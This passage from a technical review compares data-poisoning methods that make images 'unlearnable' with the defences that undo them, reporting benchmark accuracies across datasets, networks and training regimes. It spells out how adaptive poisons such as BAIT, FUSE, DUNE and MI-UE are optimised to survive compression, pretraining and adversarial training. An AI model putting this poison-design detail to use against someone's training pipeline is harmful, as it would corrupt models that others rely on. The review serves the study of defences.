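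AVATAR becomes more attractive when a trainer plans to train many networks on the same data. It is the slowest option for a single network, but slightly faster than UEraser-Max from the second one onwards. Its need for a diffusion model is harder to meet than its need for computing time. APBench's software uses a ready-made model for CIFAR-10, which the trainer downloads, but a trainer with an unusual kind of image may not find an equivalent.

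Neither D-VAE nor projection needs clean data. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, D-VAE took less than a fifth as long as adversarial training. Projection takes little longer than ordinary training.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The whole benchmark used about 3,800 hours on V100 processors and 1,100 on faster A100s, so it is easy to see why each defence got only one setting. A trainer with a few trustworthy test images could do better by adjusting the settings to the data. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, varied the JPEG quality:

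| Training data | Quality 6 | Quality 10 | Quality 20 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.52% | 83.12% | 86.57% | 88.17% |
| EM | 77.57% | 82.94% | 85.67% | 86.30% |
| REM | 78.04% | 82.20% | 84.60% | 85.24% |
| NTGA | 76.39% | 79.38% | 81.59% | 81.50% |
| AR | 78.89% | 82.83% | 86.68% | 88.41% |

A quality setting of 30 beat APBench's setting of 10 on all four poisons, including by 5.6 points on AR. But it would be a risky default, because *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that it left accuracy at only 70.94% on EM and 40.20% on LSP.

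The fixed setting may have hurt AVATAR more. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommended adding noise up to step 100, but APBench stops at step 60. On the usual schedule, this reduces the standard deviation of the noise from about 41 to about 26 on a 0–255 scale. Less noise hides less of a smooth perturbation, which could help explain why AVATAR reached 90.95% on EM in its developers' tests but 75.62% in APBench. The gap was only three points on TAP and AR, whose fine patterns need less noise to hide them.

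APBench also tests each defence alone. Combining defences does not always help. In tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson, grayscale with JPEG did slightly worse on average than JPEG alone. Projection followed by adversarial training would be a more promising pair, because projection removes the OPS pixel, which adversarial training can't handle, and adversarial training copes with TAP and AR. The combination might still be less accurate than either method at its best, because both lower accuracy on clean data.

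The list of poisons is also out of date. Qin and colleagues later added two transformer networks to the software, but its nine poisons for ordinary classifiers all date from 2023 or earlier. They don't include EntF, which weakens adversarial training even at the full radius, or CUDA, which filters images instead of adding noise to them. Newer papers also use a wider range of defences. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) tests its poison against seven, including ECLIPSE and COIN, which APBench lacks. Good results on older poisons may not carry over to newer ones. D-VAE restored accuracy to at least 86% on all eight poisons in its developers' tests, but Cai and colleagues report that it reached only 12.23% on theirs.

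## Why does the same defence give different results in a different setup?

Most of the comparisons so far use a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with every image poisoned at the usual budget. Changing any of these conditions can move a defence's result by tens of points. The trainer chooses several of them, and does so after the images have been poisoned. Yet Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of ways to protect images, that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

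### Dataset and image size

In APBench, grayscale almost completely undoes REM on CIFAR-10, with 92.27% accuracy. Qin and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives clean-training accuracy in brackets after each dataset.

| Dataset | Poison | No defence | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
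| CIFAR-100 (75.36%) | EM | 3.03% | 59.14% | 58.71% | 68.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | REM | 3.73% | 57.47% | 55.60% | 67.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSP | 2.56% | 39.45% | 52.82% | 68.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | AR | 1.87% | 16.13% | 54.73% | 55.95% |
| SVHN (96.03%) | EM | 10.33% | 65.66% | 86.14% | 90.24% |
| SVHN | REM | 14.02% | 19.59% | 90.58% | 88.26% |
| SVHN | LSP | 12.16% | 16.90% | 84.06% | 90.64% |
| SVHN | AR | 19.23% | 10.00% | 92.46% | 90.07% |
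| ImageNet-100 (72.44%) | EM | 2.94% | 12.20% | 31.73% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet-100 | REM | 3.66% | 3.95% | 40.98% | 42.14% |
| ImageNet-100 | LSP | 38.52% | 25.18% | 36.83% | 63.28% |

Grayscale's result on REM falls to 19.59% on SVHN and 3.95% on ImageNet-100. This is likely because the poisoner computes REM from a surrogate's responses, which depend on the features that predict the label in each dataset. A house number's colour is unrelated to its digit, so a surrogate trained on SVHN probably relies on differences in brightness, which grayscale preserves.

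That can't be the whole explanation, because LSP has no surrogate, yet grayscale's result on it also drops, from 64.70% on CIFAR-10 to 16.90% on SVHN. The training routine may matter. Qin and colleagues list no cropping or flipping for SVHN, so whatever remains of the pattern stays in the same place on every pass through the data.

JPEG compression works best on SVHN, presumably because the bold outline of a digit survives heavy compression. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is 17 to 23 points below clean training. Telling a hundred classes apart takes more detail, and compression at quality 10 removes much of it.

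The defences do worst on ImageNet, where none in the table exceeds 44.07% accuracy against EM and REM. With a fixed budget per pixel, larger images give the poisoner an advantage. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2 instead of 1.74. If the image's own values varied independently, a pattern spread over all of them would stand out $\sqrt{49}=7$ times as clearly as in a CIFAR-10 image. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

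The number of training images also differs. APBench's ImageNet subset has 200 per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000, and a network with few examples has less real content to learn from. JPEG averaged 61.9% in the ImageNet tests that accompanied ECLIPSE, so APBench's 31.73% to 40.98% shouldn't be read as a general figure for large images.

### A larger budget

Qin and colleagues also strengthened four poisons on CIFAR-10. They doubled the budget of EM and REM to 16/255, raised LSP's L2 norm from 1.30 to 1.74, and raised AR's from 1.00 to 1.50. The figures in brackets are changes in percentage points from the results at the usual budget.

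| Poison | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 76.76% (−15.3) | 55.96% (−24.8) | 88.09% (−5.5) | 77.82% (−4.7) |
| REM | 83.65% (−8.6) | 80.07% (−5.4) | 80.36% (−12.1) | 75.64% (−1.8) |
| LSP | 37.60% (−27.1) | 42.83% (−37.3) | 87.20% (−5.6) | 77.92% (−3.5) |
| AR | 26.10% (−9.1) | 78.24% (−6.5) | 68.42% (−21.7) | 70.14% (−11.0) |

With no defence, accuracy stayed between 11% and 20%, about the same as before. The poisons were already doing nearly all the damage they could, so their extra strength shows only when a trainer tries to remove them.

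At the higher budget, JPEG loses the most on EM and LSP, because its rounding hides a smooth change of a few steps much better than a larger one. Most of the finer patterns of REM and AR still round to zero.

Adversarial training kept its radius of 8/255, half the new budget of EM and REM, and lost less than five points on each. This fits the earlier finding that a radius of half the budget is often enough. UEraser-Max lost almost 22 points on AR, more than on any other poison. This is harder to explain, because AR's noise is still weaker on average than LSP's.

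### When some of the images are clean

High accuracy on partly poisoned data may come entirely from the clean part, so Fu and colleagues also trained a network on the clean images alone. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and poisoned a random share of the images with REM, prepared for a radius of 4/255.

| Share poisoned | 2/255, mixture | 2/255, clean part | 4/255, mixture | 4/255, clean part |
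|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.36% | 91.30% | 89.60% | 88.17% |
| 40% | 90.22% | 90.31% | 89.34% | 86.76% |
| 60% | 88.45% | 88.65% | 89.61% | 85.07% |
| 80% | 82.98% | 83.37% | 88.09% | 79.41% |
| 100% | 30.69% | – | 48.16% | – |

With 80% of the data poisoned and a radius of 2/255, training on the mixture gives 82.98% accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gives 83.37%, so the owner's images added nothing to accuracy, as the owner intended. The high accuracy from the mixture is therefore not evidence that the defence worked.

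At 4/255 the same images add 8.7 points and bring accuracy to 88.09%, close to the 89.51% from adversarial training on fully clean data. This is surprising because accuracy at that radius is only 48.16% when REM covers the whole training set. Clean images don't contain the shortcut, so a network has to learn real content to fit them. Once it has learned that content and the larger radius has weakened the shortcut, it can apparently learn from the poisoned images too. REM's resistance at 4/255 therefore depends on the owner controlling nearly all of the data, and someone protecting their own selfies doesn't have that control.

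EM is weaker in the same test. At 2/255 and 80% poisoned, the mixture reached 91.14%, almost eight points above the clean part.

### A different network

Poisons generally transfer between networks. Qin and colleagues made EM and REM on a ResNet-18, added LSP and AR, and trained four other networks on the results. With no defence, accuracy was between 11.83% and 21.45% in all 16 cases. The defences transferred less evenly:

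| Network | EM, JPEG | EM, UEraser-Max | AR, JPEG | AR, UEraser-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.72% | 93.61% | 84.75% | 90.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.88% | 85.89% | 80.24% | 81.40% |
| SENet-18 | 79.35% | 83.27% | 79.29% | 75.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.96% | 82.71% | 68.14% | 73.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.42% | 82.37% | 81.12% | 82.36% |

UEraser-Max lost 8 to 11 points on EM and 8 to 17 on AR when the network changed. On AR, its average over the four new networks was 78.1%, compared with 77.2% for JPEG and 85.6% for AVATAR, so it lost most of its advantage over JPEG.

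MobileNetV2 also scores low with JPEG, so it may be a weaker network. That doesn't explain ResNet-50's low scores, because ResNet-50 reached 92.69% on REM and 93.08% on LSP with the same defence. UEraser-Max's high scores on EM and AR may depend on something particular to ResNet-18, or on training settings that suit it.

REM's resistance to adversarial training depends on the network. In tests by Fu and colleagues, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 48.16% accuracy on ResNet-18, 40.65% on ResNet-50 and 65.23% on VGG-16. On DenseNet-121 it reached 81.48%, less than two points below the 83.27% reached with clean data. REM still works on DenseNet-121 in ordinary training, where APBench reports 21.45% accuracy, so only its resistance to adversarial training fails to transfer.

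Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 may be poor at adversarial training, since it had the lowest clean accuracy of their five networks. But it isn't obvious why a network that learns less from clean images should also rely less on a shortcut. DenseNet-121 would still have been the best choice for a trainer who suspected REM, despite its low clean accuracy.

### Training without labels

Contrastive learning first trains the network without labels. The trainer makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, and to give different images dissimilar features. The alterations are stronger than in ordinary training and include crops of varying size, colour changes and occasional grayscale. The trainer then freezes the network and uses the labels to train a linear classifier on its features.

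Most poisons designed for supervised training have little effect on contrastive learning. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested 13 of them on SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. Training on clean CIFAR-10 gave 91.3% accuracy. Ten of the poisons, including EM, REM, LSP, AR, OPS and EntF, left accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%. The three adversarial poisons reduced it much more, to 48.4% for TAP, 41.5% for the version of TAP without a fixed wrong class, and 37.3% for SEP.

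Switching to contrastive learning is therefore a good defence against most of the older poisons. Its results are also unusually consistent across poisons, whereas adversarial training works less well against OPS and EntF. However, it is slow, as the SimCLR runs took 1,000 passes through the data and the supervised runs took 200.

The main reason is probably that a pattern shared by a class predicts its label, and the network sees no labels while it is learning features. To see why the adversarial poisons are different, Wang, Zhu and Gao measured two properties of the features:

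$$\mathcal{A}=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{U}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\|_2^2}$$

Here $g$ gives an image's features scaled to length 1, $\pi$ and $\tau$ are random alterations, and $x$ and $z$ are images drawn separately. $\mathcal{A}$ is small when two versions of one image get similar features, and $\mathcal{U}$ is small when the features of different images spread out. For each poison, they subtracted the value on poisoned images from the value on clean ones. A large gap means the features of clean and poisoned images are arranged differently, so a linear classifier fitted to the poisoned features doesn't suit the clean ones.

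Across 16 poisons, including three made for contrastive learning, the gaps correlated with accuracy at −0.82 and −0.88. The poisons fall into an effective group and an ineffective one, so these correlations are less informative than they would be if the 16 cases were evenly spread.

Poisoners can also aim at contrastive learning directly. The poison that APBench calls UCL lowers the contrastive loss in the way EM lowers the classification loss. It often has little effect on supervised training, so TUE adds a term that makes the noise linearly separable by class. Qin and colleagues tested both with SimCLR and with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method:

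| Defence | UCL, SimCLR | UCL, MoCo-v2 | TUE, SimCLR | TUE, MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 53.78% | 57.10% | 66.73% |
| Grayscale | 46.91% | 53.34% | 56.37% | 64.95% |
| JPEG | 66.76% | 65.44% | 67.54% | 67.28% |
| UEraser-Lite | 68.42% | 72.13% | 66.59% | 74.82% |
| AVATAR | 83.22% | 83.08% | 84.24% | 82.48% |

Grayscale does nothing, as expected, because these poisons were built to survive the random grayscale that contrastive learning already uses. AVATAR restores accuracy to about 83%, while JPEG averages 67% and hardly helps against TUE on MoCo-v2. Damage to the photographs may explain some of JPEG's shortfall, but APBench has no contrastive run on compressed clean images to measure this. UEraser-Lite is at a disadvantage because Qin and colleagues applied it once, before training, instead of drawing new alterations on each pass.

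### Poisons for training with and without labels

Wang, Zhu and Gao then looked for a faster way to damage both supervised and contrastive training. They trained a supervised network with the strong alterations used in contrastive learning and found that its contrastive loss fell along with its classification loss. A poisoner can therefore imitate contrastive training by adding those alterations to an existing poisoning method. Adding them to EM gives augmented unlearnable examples (AUE), and adding them to TAP gives augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP). Each takes under three hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 48 hours for UCL and 8.5 for TUE.

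The strength of the alterations used to make the poison matters a great deal. SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy when trained on AUE made with the weakest setting, but only 52.4% with the chosen setting. Stronger grayscale accounted for most of the drop, since strengthening it alone gave 58.7%, while strengthening cropping alone gave 88.7%. For AAP, cropping mattered more.

Contrastive learning also takes a larger budget to disrupt. At 2/255, AUE cut supervised accuracy to 34.5% but left SimCLR at 84.8%.

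The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for several defences at the usual budget, using the version of AAP with a fixed wrong class. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Defence | AUE, supervised | AAP, supervised | AUE, SimCLR | AAP, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 9.2% | 52.4% | 39.1% |
| Grayscale | 18.2% | 9.1% | – | – |
| JPEG | 84.9% | 84.3% | – | – |
| UEraser-Max | 72.8% | 79.5% | – | – |
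| Gaussian blur | – | – | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| AVATAR | 85.0% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

Standard UEraser restored supervised accuracy to 92.7% on TUE but only 63.2% on AUE. The poisoner optimises AUE's noise to keep working under random crops and colour changes, which are similar to the changes UEraser uses to break a shortcut. JPEG, AVATAR and adversarial training work in other ways and give about their usual results on AUE.

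A trainer with some clean labelled images can also freeze the model's features and fit only the final linear classifier to those images. This weakened AUE, AAP and the older adversarial poisons, because the frozen features still held useful information. It did not help against UCL or TUE, which damage the features.

AUE's effect also depends heavily on the dataset. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the accuracy of supervised training and all four contrastive methods tested from between 61.8% and 77.8% to 7.5% or less.

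### Starting from a pretrained network

People with a small dataset usually fine-tune a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet, meaning they continue its training instead of starting from random values. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that fine-tuning alone removes much of a poison's effect. They fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. GUE is a poison that uses a trained network to generate its noise, and BAIT is the researchers' own poison.

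| Training data | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10% |
| EM | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The from-scratch figures for EM and LSP match those in the original papers, so the two columns may not come from identical set-ups, but the differences between them are far too large for that to matter. GUE's resistance doesn't extend to other networks, as accuracy on it was 71.42% with a pretrained ResNet-50 and 72.31% with DenseNet-121.

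For a network that starts from random weights, the shortcut is the easiest way to predict the labels. A pretrained network already has features for fur, wheels and wings. Connecting those to the labels lowers the loss quickly, so the shortcut has less of an advantage.

Three observations by Li and colleagues support this. Accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. EM hardly moved the parameters of a network trained from scratch, but it moved those of a pretrained network about as far as clean data did. In the pretrained network, test accuracy also rose with training accuracy.

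The pretraining data has to be relevant. A network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58% accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 poisoned with EM, while one pretrained on images of house numbers reached 28.33%. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 also gave higher accuracy with TUE, REM, LSP and GUE.

The earlier evidence includes an exception, in which Wu and colleagues started with a network that already classified clean images well, and further training on OPS images still ruined it. Li and colleagues did not include OPS, and a network may come to rely on a pattern as easy to learn as one fixed pixel even when it already has good features.

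BAIT is designed to overcome pretraining. It gives each class $i$ one perturbation $\delta^i$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

where $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $y^i$ is that class's label, and $j$ is a different class. The constraint describes a pretrained surrogate learning from poisoned images in the normal way. The poisoner then puts the cat perturbation on a picture of a dog and adjusts it until the surrogate answers "cat". A perturbation that passes this test outweighs the content of the picture. The poisoner begins with the wrong class that the surrogate finds most plausible and ends with the least plausible one, which lowered accuracy from 23.68% to 14.40%.

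Simply giving an older poison a pretrained surrogate helped much less. EM made this way still left 59.84%.

Heavy JPEG compression works against BAIT. At quality 10, training on the poisoned data gives 68.08% accuracy, compared with 73.95% for clean data compressed the same way. At quality 20, accuracy with the poisoned data is only 27.48%. Orthogonal projection might also remove BAIT's perturbations, as it does those of class-wise EM, because BAIT uses one perturbation per class, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

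### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also keep some pretrained layers fixed. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this with a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks.

| Training data | From scratch | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| EM | 18.47% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
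| REM | 17.25% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| AR | 13.91% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Freezing the early blocks helps far more than freezing the late ones. To see why, Wang, Ni and colleagues measured how much a perturbation changes a layer's output, relative to the size of that output:

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the network up to that layer. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, this ratio grew from layer to layer. In one with frozen early layers, it was much smaller from the start. They attribute this to frequency: natural images have most of their energy in broad, smooth variation, the early layers are tuned to that, and the perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail.

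A simpler explanation may fit the results equally well. Frozen layers never train on the poison, so they can't develop filters that detect it. AR is the clearest example, because its noise is easy to classify with the right 3 × 3 filters and very hard without them. Freezing the early blocks prevents the network from learning these filters, and accuracy under AR rises by 65 points. When the late blocks are frozen instead, the network can still learn them, and AR is as effective as it is with no freezing.

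The trainer can strengthen the effect during pretraining by attaching small classifiers to the early layers, so that those layers are also trained to predict the class. With the strongest setting, accuracy rose to 80.57% on EM and 77.23% on NTGA.

Wang, Ni and colleagues designed their poison, shallow semantic camouflage (SSC), to pass through the frozen layers. While the surrogate trains, a penalty keeps its early features on the poisoned image close to those of a pretrained reference network on the clean image. Wang, Ni and colleagues call the perturbations channel-level because the penalty compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together but not where in the image this happens.

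With early layers frozen after ImageNet pretraining, SSC reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, while the best of seven older poisons reduced it to 46.88%. SSC was less effective when the trainer used VGG-11 (42.17%) or the extra classifiers at their strongest (55.29%), so it weakens this defence but does not defeat it. The paper does not test SSC against compression or diffusion models.

Its other experiments show why a poisoner can't just copy the trainer's network. Poisons computed on the same pretrained weights the trainer started from held accuracy to 28%. When the trainer started from different weights, accuracy was 45% or more.

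### Learning several tasks at once

A shortcut works by predicting the classification label, but a trainer may want the images for another task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained one network on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs, to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and segment the images. Poisons including EM, OPS and AR had little effect on any of the tasks, even scene classification, and the small changes were close to those from random noise.

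They attribute this mainly to conflicts between the tasks. Estimating depth may also force the shared layers to learn what the photograph contains, which would help the classifier much as pretraining does.

Some results suggest that poisons can affect tasks other than the one they were made for. When Li and colleagues added BAIT's perturbations to a dataset for outlining objects, the standard overlap score fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 65.8% to 44.6% for boats, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. That network learned only one task, so no other task pushed it towards the images' content.

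Ye, Su and Qian also offer an account of unlearnability in terms of the loss landscape, the surface that shows the training loss for every setting of the parameters. In a flat region, a training step barely changes the loss, so the network learns little. For the parameters $\theta_l$ of one layer, they measure

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\ \big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|$$

which is the largest change in loss that a small shift $v$ can cause. They count how many parameters exceed a threshold during training, and divide by the count for clean data. A low ratio, which they call the unlearnable distance, is supposed to mean that the data is hard to learn from. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.187 for EM and 0.157 for OPS.

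The measure is a poor guide for someone training a model. TAP is among the most damaging poisons, but it scored 1.639, higher than clean data, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it isn't truly unlearnable. On their ImageNet subset, every poison except EM scored above 1 while accuracy was below 6%. Adversarial training and UEraser-Max lowered EM's score, to 0.120 and 0.127, which should mean that they made the data harder to learn from. But APBench shows both restoring accuracy to more than 80%. The loss surface could also be flat simply because a network that has found the shortcut has almost no loss left to change.

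### Text and audio

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. Wang, Ni and colleagues mention a poison for image-caption pairs that alters the picture and adds trigger words to the text, and they cite one for voice recordings that combines unlearnable examples with watermarks. APBench tests its defences only on images. Some of these defences, such as grayscale and JPEG compression, have no direct equivalent for other kinds of data because they depend on how pictures store colour and detail. Adversarial training needs a measure of distance between examples. The smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces a character or a word, so text has no close equivalent to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

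## What happens when the poison is designed to survive the defences?

Most of the poisons described so far predate the defences that undo them. A poisoner who knows those defences can try to design around them, but must do so before releasing the images, while the trainer can choose a defence afterwards. In their survey of image protections, Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore separate three levels of testing: a fixed training pipeline, routine processing such as compression, and countermeasures from someone who knows how the protection works. They write that claims of protection most often fail at the third level.

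### Building compression into the poison

EM computes noise that makes the altered images easy for a surrogate to fit. A poisoner who expects compression can ask for images that are easy to fit *after* compression:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'(C(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $C$ is the compression. Grayscale conversion fits into this easily, because it is only a weighted sum. JPEG is harder because it rounds, and rounding ignores most small changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The poisoner has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the noise.

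In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson tested poisons adapted to the paper's compression defence and concluded that even these fell short of ideal protection. This result was not a given, because attackers who target trained models can get past such preprocessing once they know about it.

JPEG's rounding suggests one reason. At quality 10, JPEG erases a faint checkerboard, but brightening a whole 8 × 8 block by 8 steps still changes the block's stored brightness about four times in five. To survive both JPEG and grayscale, a poison within the usual budget therefore needs coarse patterns of light and dark, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 16 blocks to put them in.

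Three poisons from 2026 take other approaches. FUSE spreads its signal over both coarse and fine patterns, DUNE adds a colour shift to its pixel noise, and MI-UE changes how the surrogate's features group together. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as measured by each poison's designers. A dash marks a test they did not report.

| Defence | FUSE | DUNE | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
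| None | 9.41% | 13.26% | 9.95% |
| Grayscale | – | 10.18% | – |
| JPEG | 54.56% | 28.88% | 81.93% |
| Adversarial training | 10.80% | 24.96% | 70.56% |
| UEraser | – | 19.55% | 67.14% |
| Projection | 10.50% | 12.81% | 19.29% |
| Strong augmentation and noise | 25.07% | 11.49% | – |
| COIN | – | 19.21% | – |
| AVATAR | – | 26.73% | 86.18% |
| ECLIPSE | – | 57.49% | – |
| D-VAE | 12.23% | 39.84% | 84.86% |

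The JPEG figure for FUSE also includes a low-pass filter, which removes an image's finest patterns.

### FUSE: a signal at every frequency

Cai and colleagues first applied a low-pass filter to older poisons. Accuracy rose from 13.54% to 54.16% on LSP and from 10.03% to 52.16% on TUE. They concluded that existing poisons depend on fine patterns, although accuracy on class-wise EM rose only from 16.42% to 23.56%.

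A small generator network produces FUSE's perturbations. At each step of its training, the poisoner deletes a random band of frequencies from the poisoned image and adjusts the generator so that the surrogate can still predict the label from the rest. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f'(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)-H(\delta),\qquad H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\ln P(u,v)$$

where $T$ deletes the band and $P(u,v)$ is the share of the perturbation's energy at one frequency. The entropy $H$ is highest when the energy is evenly spread, so subtracting it discourages the generator from relying on a few frequencies. Further terms push the surrogate towards the same prediction from the coarse half of the image as from the fine half, and keep the distortion of the two halves similar.

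Deleting random bands does most of the work. Without it, accuracy after low-pass filtering was 57.35%, compared with 10.13% for the full method.

JPEG is still a partial defence. At quality 10, accuracy under poisoning was 54.56%, as shown in the table, compared with 82.24% for clean images processed in the same way. Accuracy under poisoning fell to 31.60% at quality 30 and 10.98% at quality 90. Only the mildest settings gave results near random guessing, although Cai and colleagues describe the results that way across a wide range of qualities.

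The result for adversarial training is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the training radius matched FUSE's budget of 8/255, a final accuracy of 10.80% would mean that the network did barely better than guessing on its own training task, or that what it learned did not carry over to test images. A smaller radius would also explain the result, but Cai and colleagues don't give the radius. Their comparison figures for clean data, EM, LSP and AR match those in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* to two decimal places, so those rows probably come from a different set-up.

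Projection's failure is also unexpected, because Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as class-wise, and projection restored accuracy to almost 90% against class-wise EM. But FUSE's generator takes each image as input, so its perturbations may vary too much within a class for a linear classifier to capture.

FUSE's results do not seem to come from larger changes to the images. Its mean squared error over 100 images corresponds to a typical change of about 3.3 steps per pixel value, close to EM's 3.2. Of the six poisons compared, it also scored best on LPIPS, which uses a network's features to measure visible difference. The paper includes no test with human viewers.

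Using a pretrained network weakens FUSE far more than any defence in the table. Cai and colleagues took CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and fine-tuned its last layers on FUSE's images. Accuracy was 86.24%, compared with 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images and 79.21% with no fine-tuning. The poisoned images therefore improved the network's accuracy by about seven percentage points, even though their owner wanted to prevent the network from learning from them.

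### DUNE: pixel noise and a colour shift

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* describes DUNE, which combines two changes. In the first, which resembles TAP, the poisoner pushes each image towards a fixed wrong class with 30 steps of projected gradient descent, within a budget of 8/255. The gradients are averaged over five snapshots of a surrogate model saved during training.

The second change adds one constant to every red value in an image, another to every green value and a third to every blue value. All images in a class get the same three constants. The poisoner chooses them by particle swarm optimisation, a search that moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far.

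The designers' tests of each part show that the colour shift provides most of the resistance. With only the pixel noise, JPEG restored accuracy to 80.65% and adversarial training to 77.50%. With only the colour shift, JPEG reached 31.93% and adversarial training 28.96%, but grayscale reached 64.44%. The pixel noise compensates for that weakness because grayscale does little against TAP-like patterns.

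However, the 8/255 limit applies only to the pixel noise. The colour search penalises visible changes, but its penalty for pixel error starts only when the peak signal-to-noise ratio falls below 20 decibels. That is a typical change of about 25 steps, three times the usual budget. The paper doesn't list the shifts the search chose, so the actual changes may be smaller. But most of the poisons DUNE competes with had to stay within a much tighter limit, and a shift of 25 steps is large compared with JPEG's rounding at quality 10.

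The DUNE paper did test defences adapted to its poison. One adds random colour shifts and pixel noise to each training image, and accuracy stayed below 30%. Another replaces the pixel noise with adversarial training and did somewhat better. Random colour shifts are a weak choice because they average to zero and leave the difference between the classes in place. Random noise fails in the Gaussian example for the same reason.

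It would be more direct to subtract each image's own average colour. If $\delta$ is the pixel noise, $c_y$ the colour shift for class $y$, and a bar marks the average over one image's pixels in each channel, then

$$(x+\delta+c_y)-\overline{(x+\delta+c_y)}=(x-\bar{x})+(\delta-\bar{\delta})$$

and the colour shift disappears, except where it pushed a value past black or white. JPEG can then deal with the pixel noise.

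The paper also tests a similar defence, which normalises each colour channel within each image and then applies JPEG. This raised accuracy on DUNE to 67.97%, from 28.88% with JPEG alone. The same combination gave between 79% and 82% on six older poisons, so DUNE still lowers accuracy by 11 to 14 points more than they do. The paper presents this as further evidence of robustness, but it also shows that two simple operations recover most of the accuracy that JPEG alone could not.

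DUNE also lost its advantage over UEraser on larger images. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, UEraser reached 49.22% on DUNE and between 49.80% and 53.40% on four older poisons. The other defences tested there stayed at or below 15%.

### MI-UE: resisting a larger training radius

Zhu and colleagues designed MI-UE from their finding that effective poisons lower the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for poisoned ones. Mutual information is hard to minimise directly, so they make the features of each class more alike. For image $j$ in a batch, the main part of the loss is

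$$\ln\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the surrogate's feature list for the poisoned image and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity. The loss falls when images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes do not. The poisoner alternates between improving the perturbations and training the surrogate on the result.

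Zhu and colleagues argue that if the poisoned features barely vary within a class, they can reveal little about the clean image beyond its class. They support this with an upper bound on the mutual information between the clean and poisoned features, which shrinks as the poisoned features' spread shrinks. The bound also depends on how much uncertainty remains about the poisoned features once the clean ones are known. They treat that term as constant, but a different poison could change it, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

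MI-UE's strength is its effect on adversarial training. The last column gives the most damaging of the nine other poisons at each radius.

| Training radius | Clean | MI-UE | Most damaging other poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.45% | 9.95% | 11.21% (adversarial) |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 17.39% | 17.66% (GUE) |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 31.79% | 29.77% (SEM) |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 45.55% | 76.84% (EntF) |
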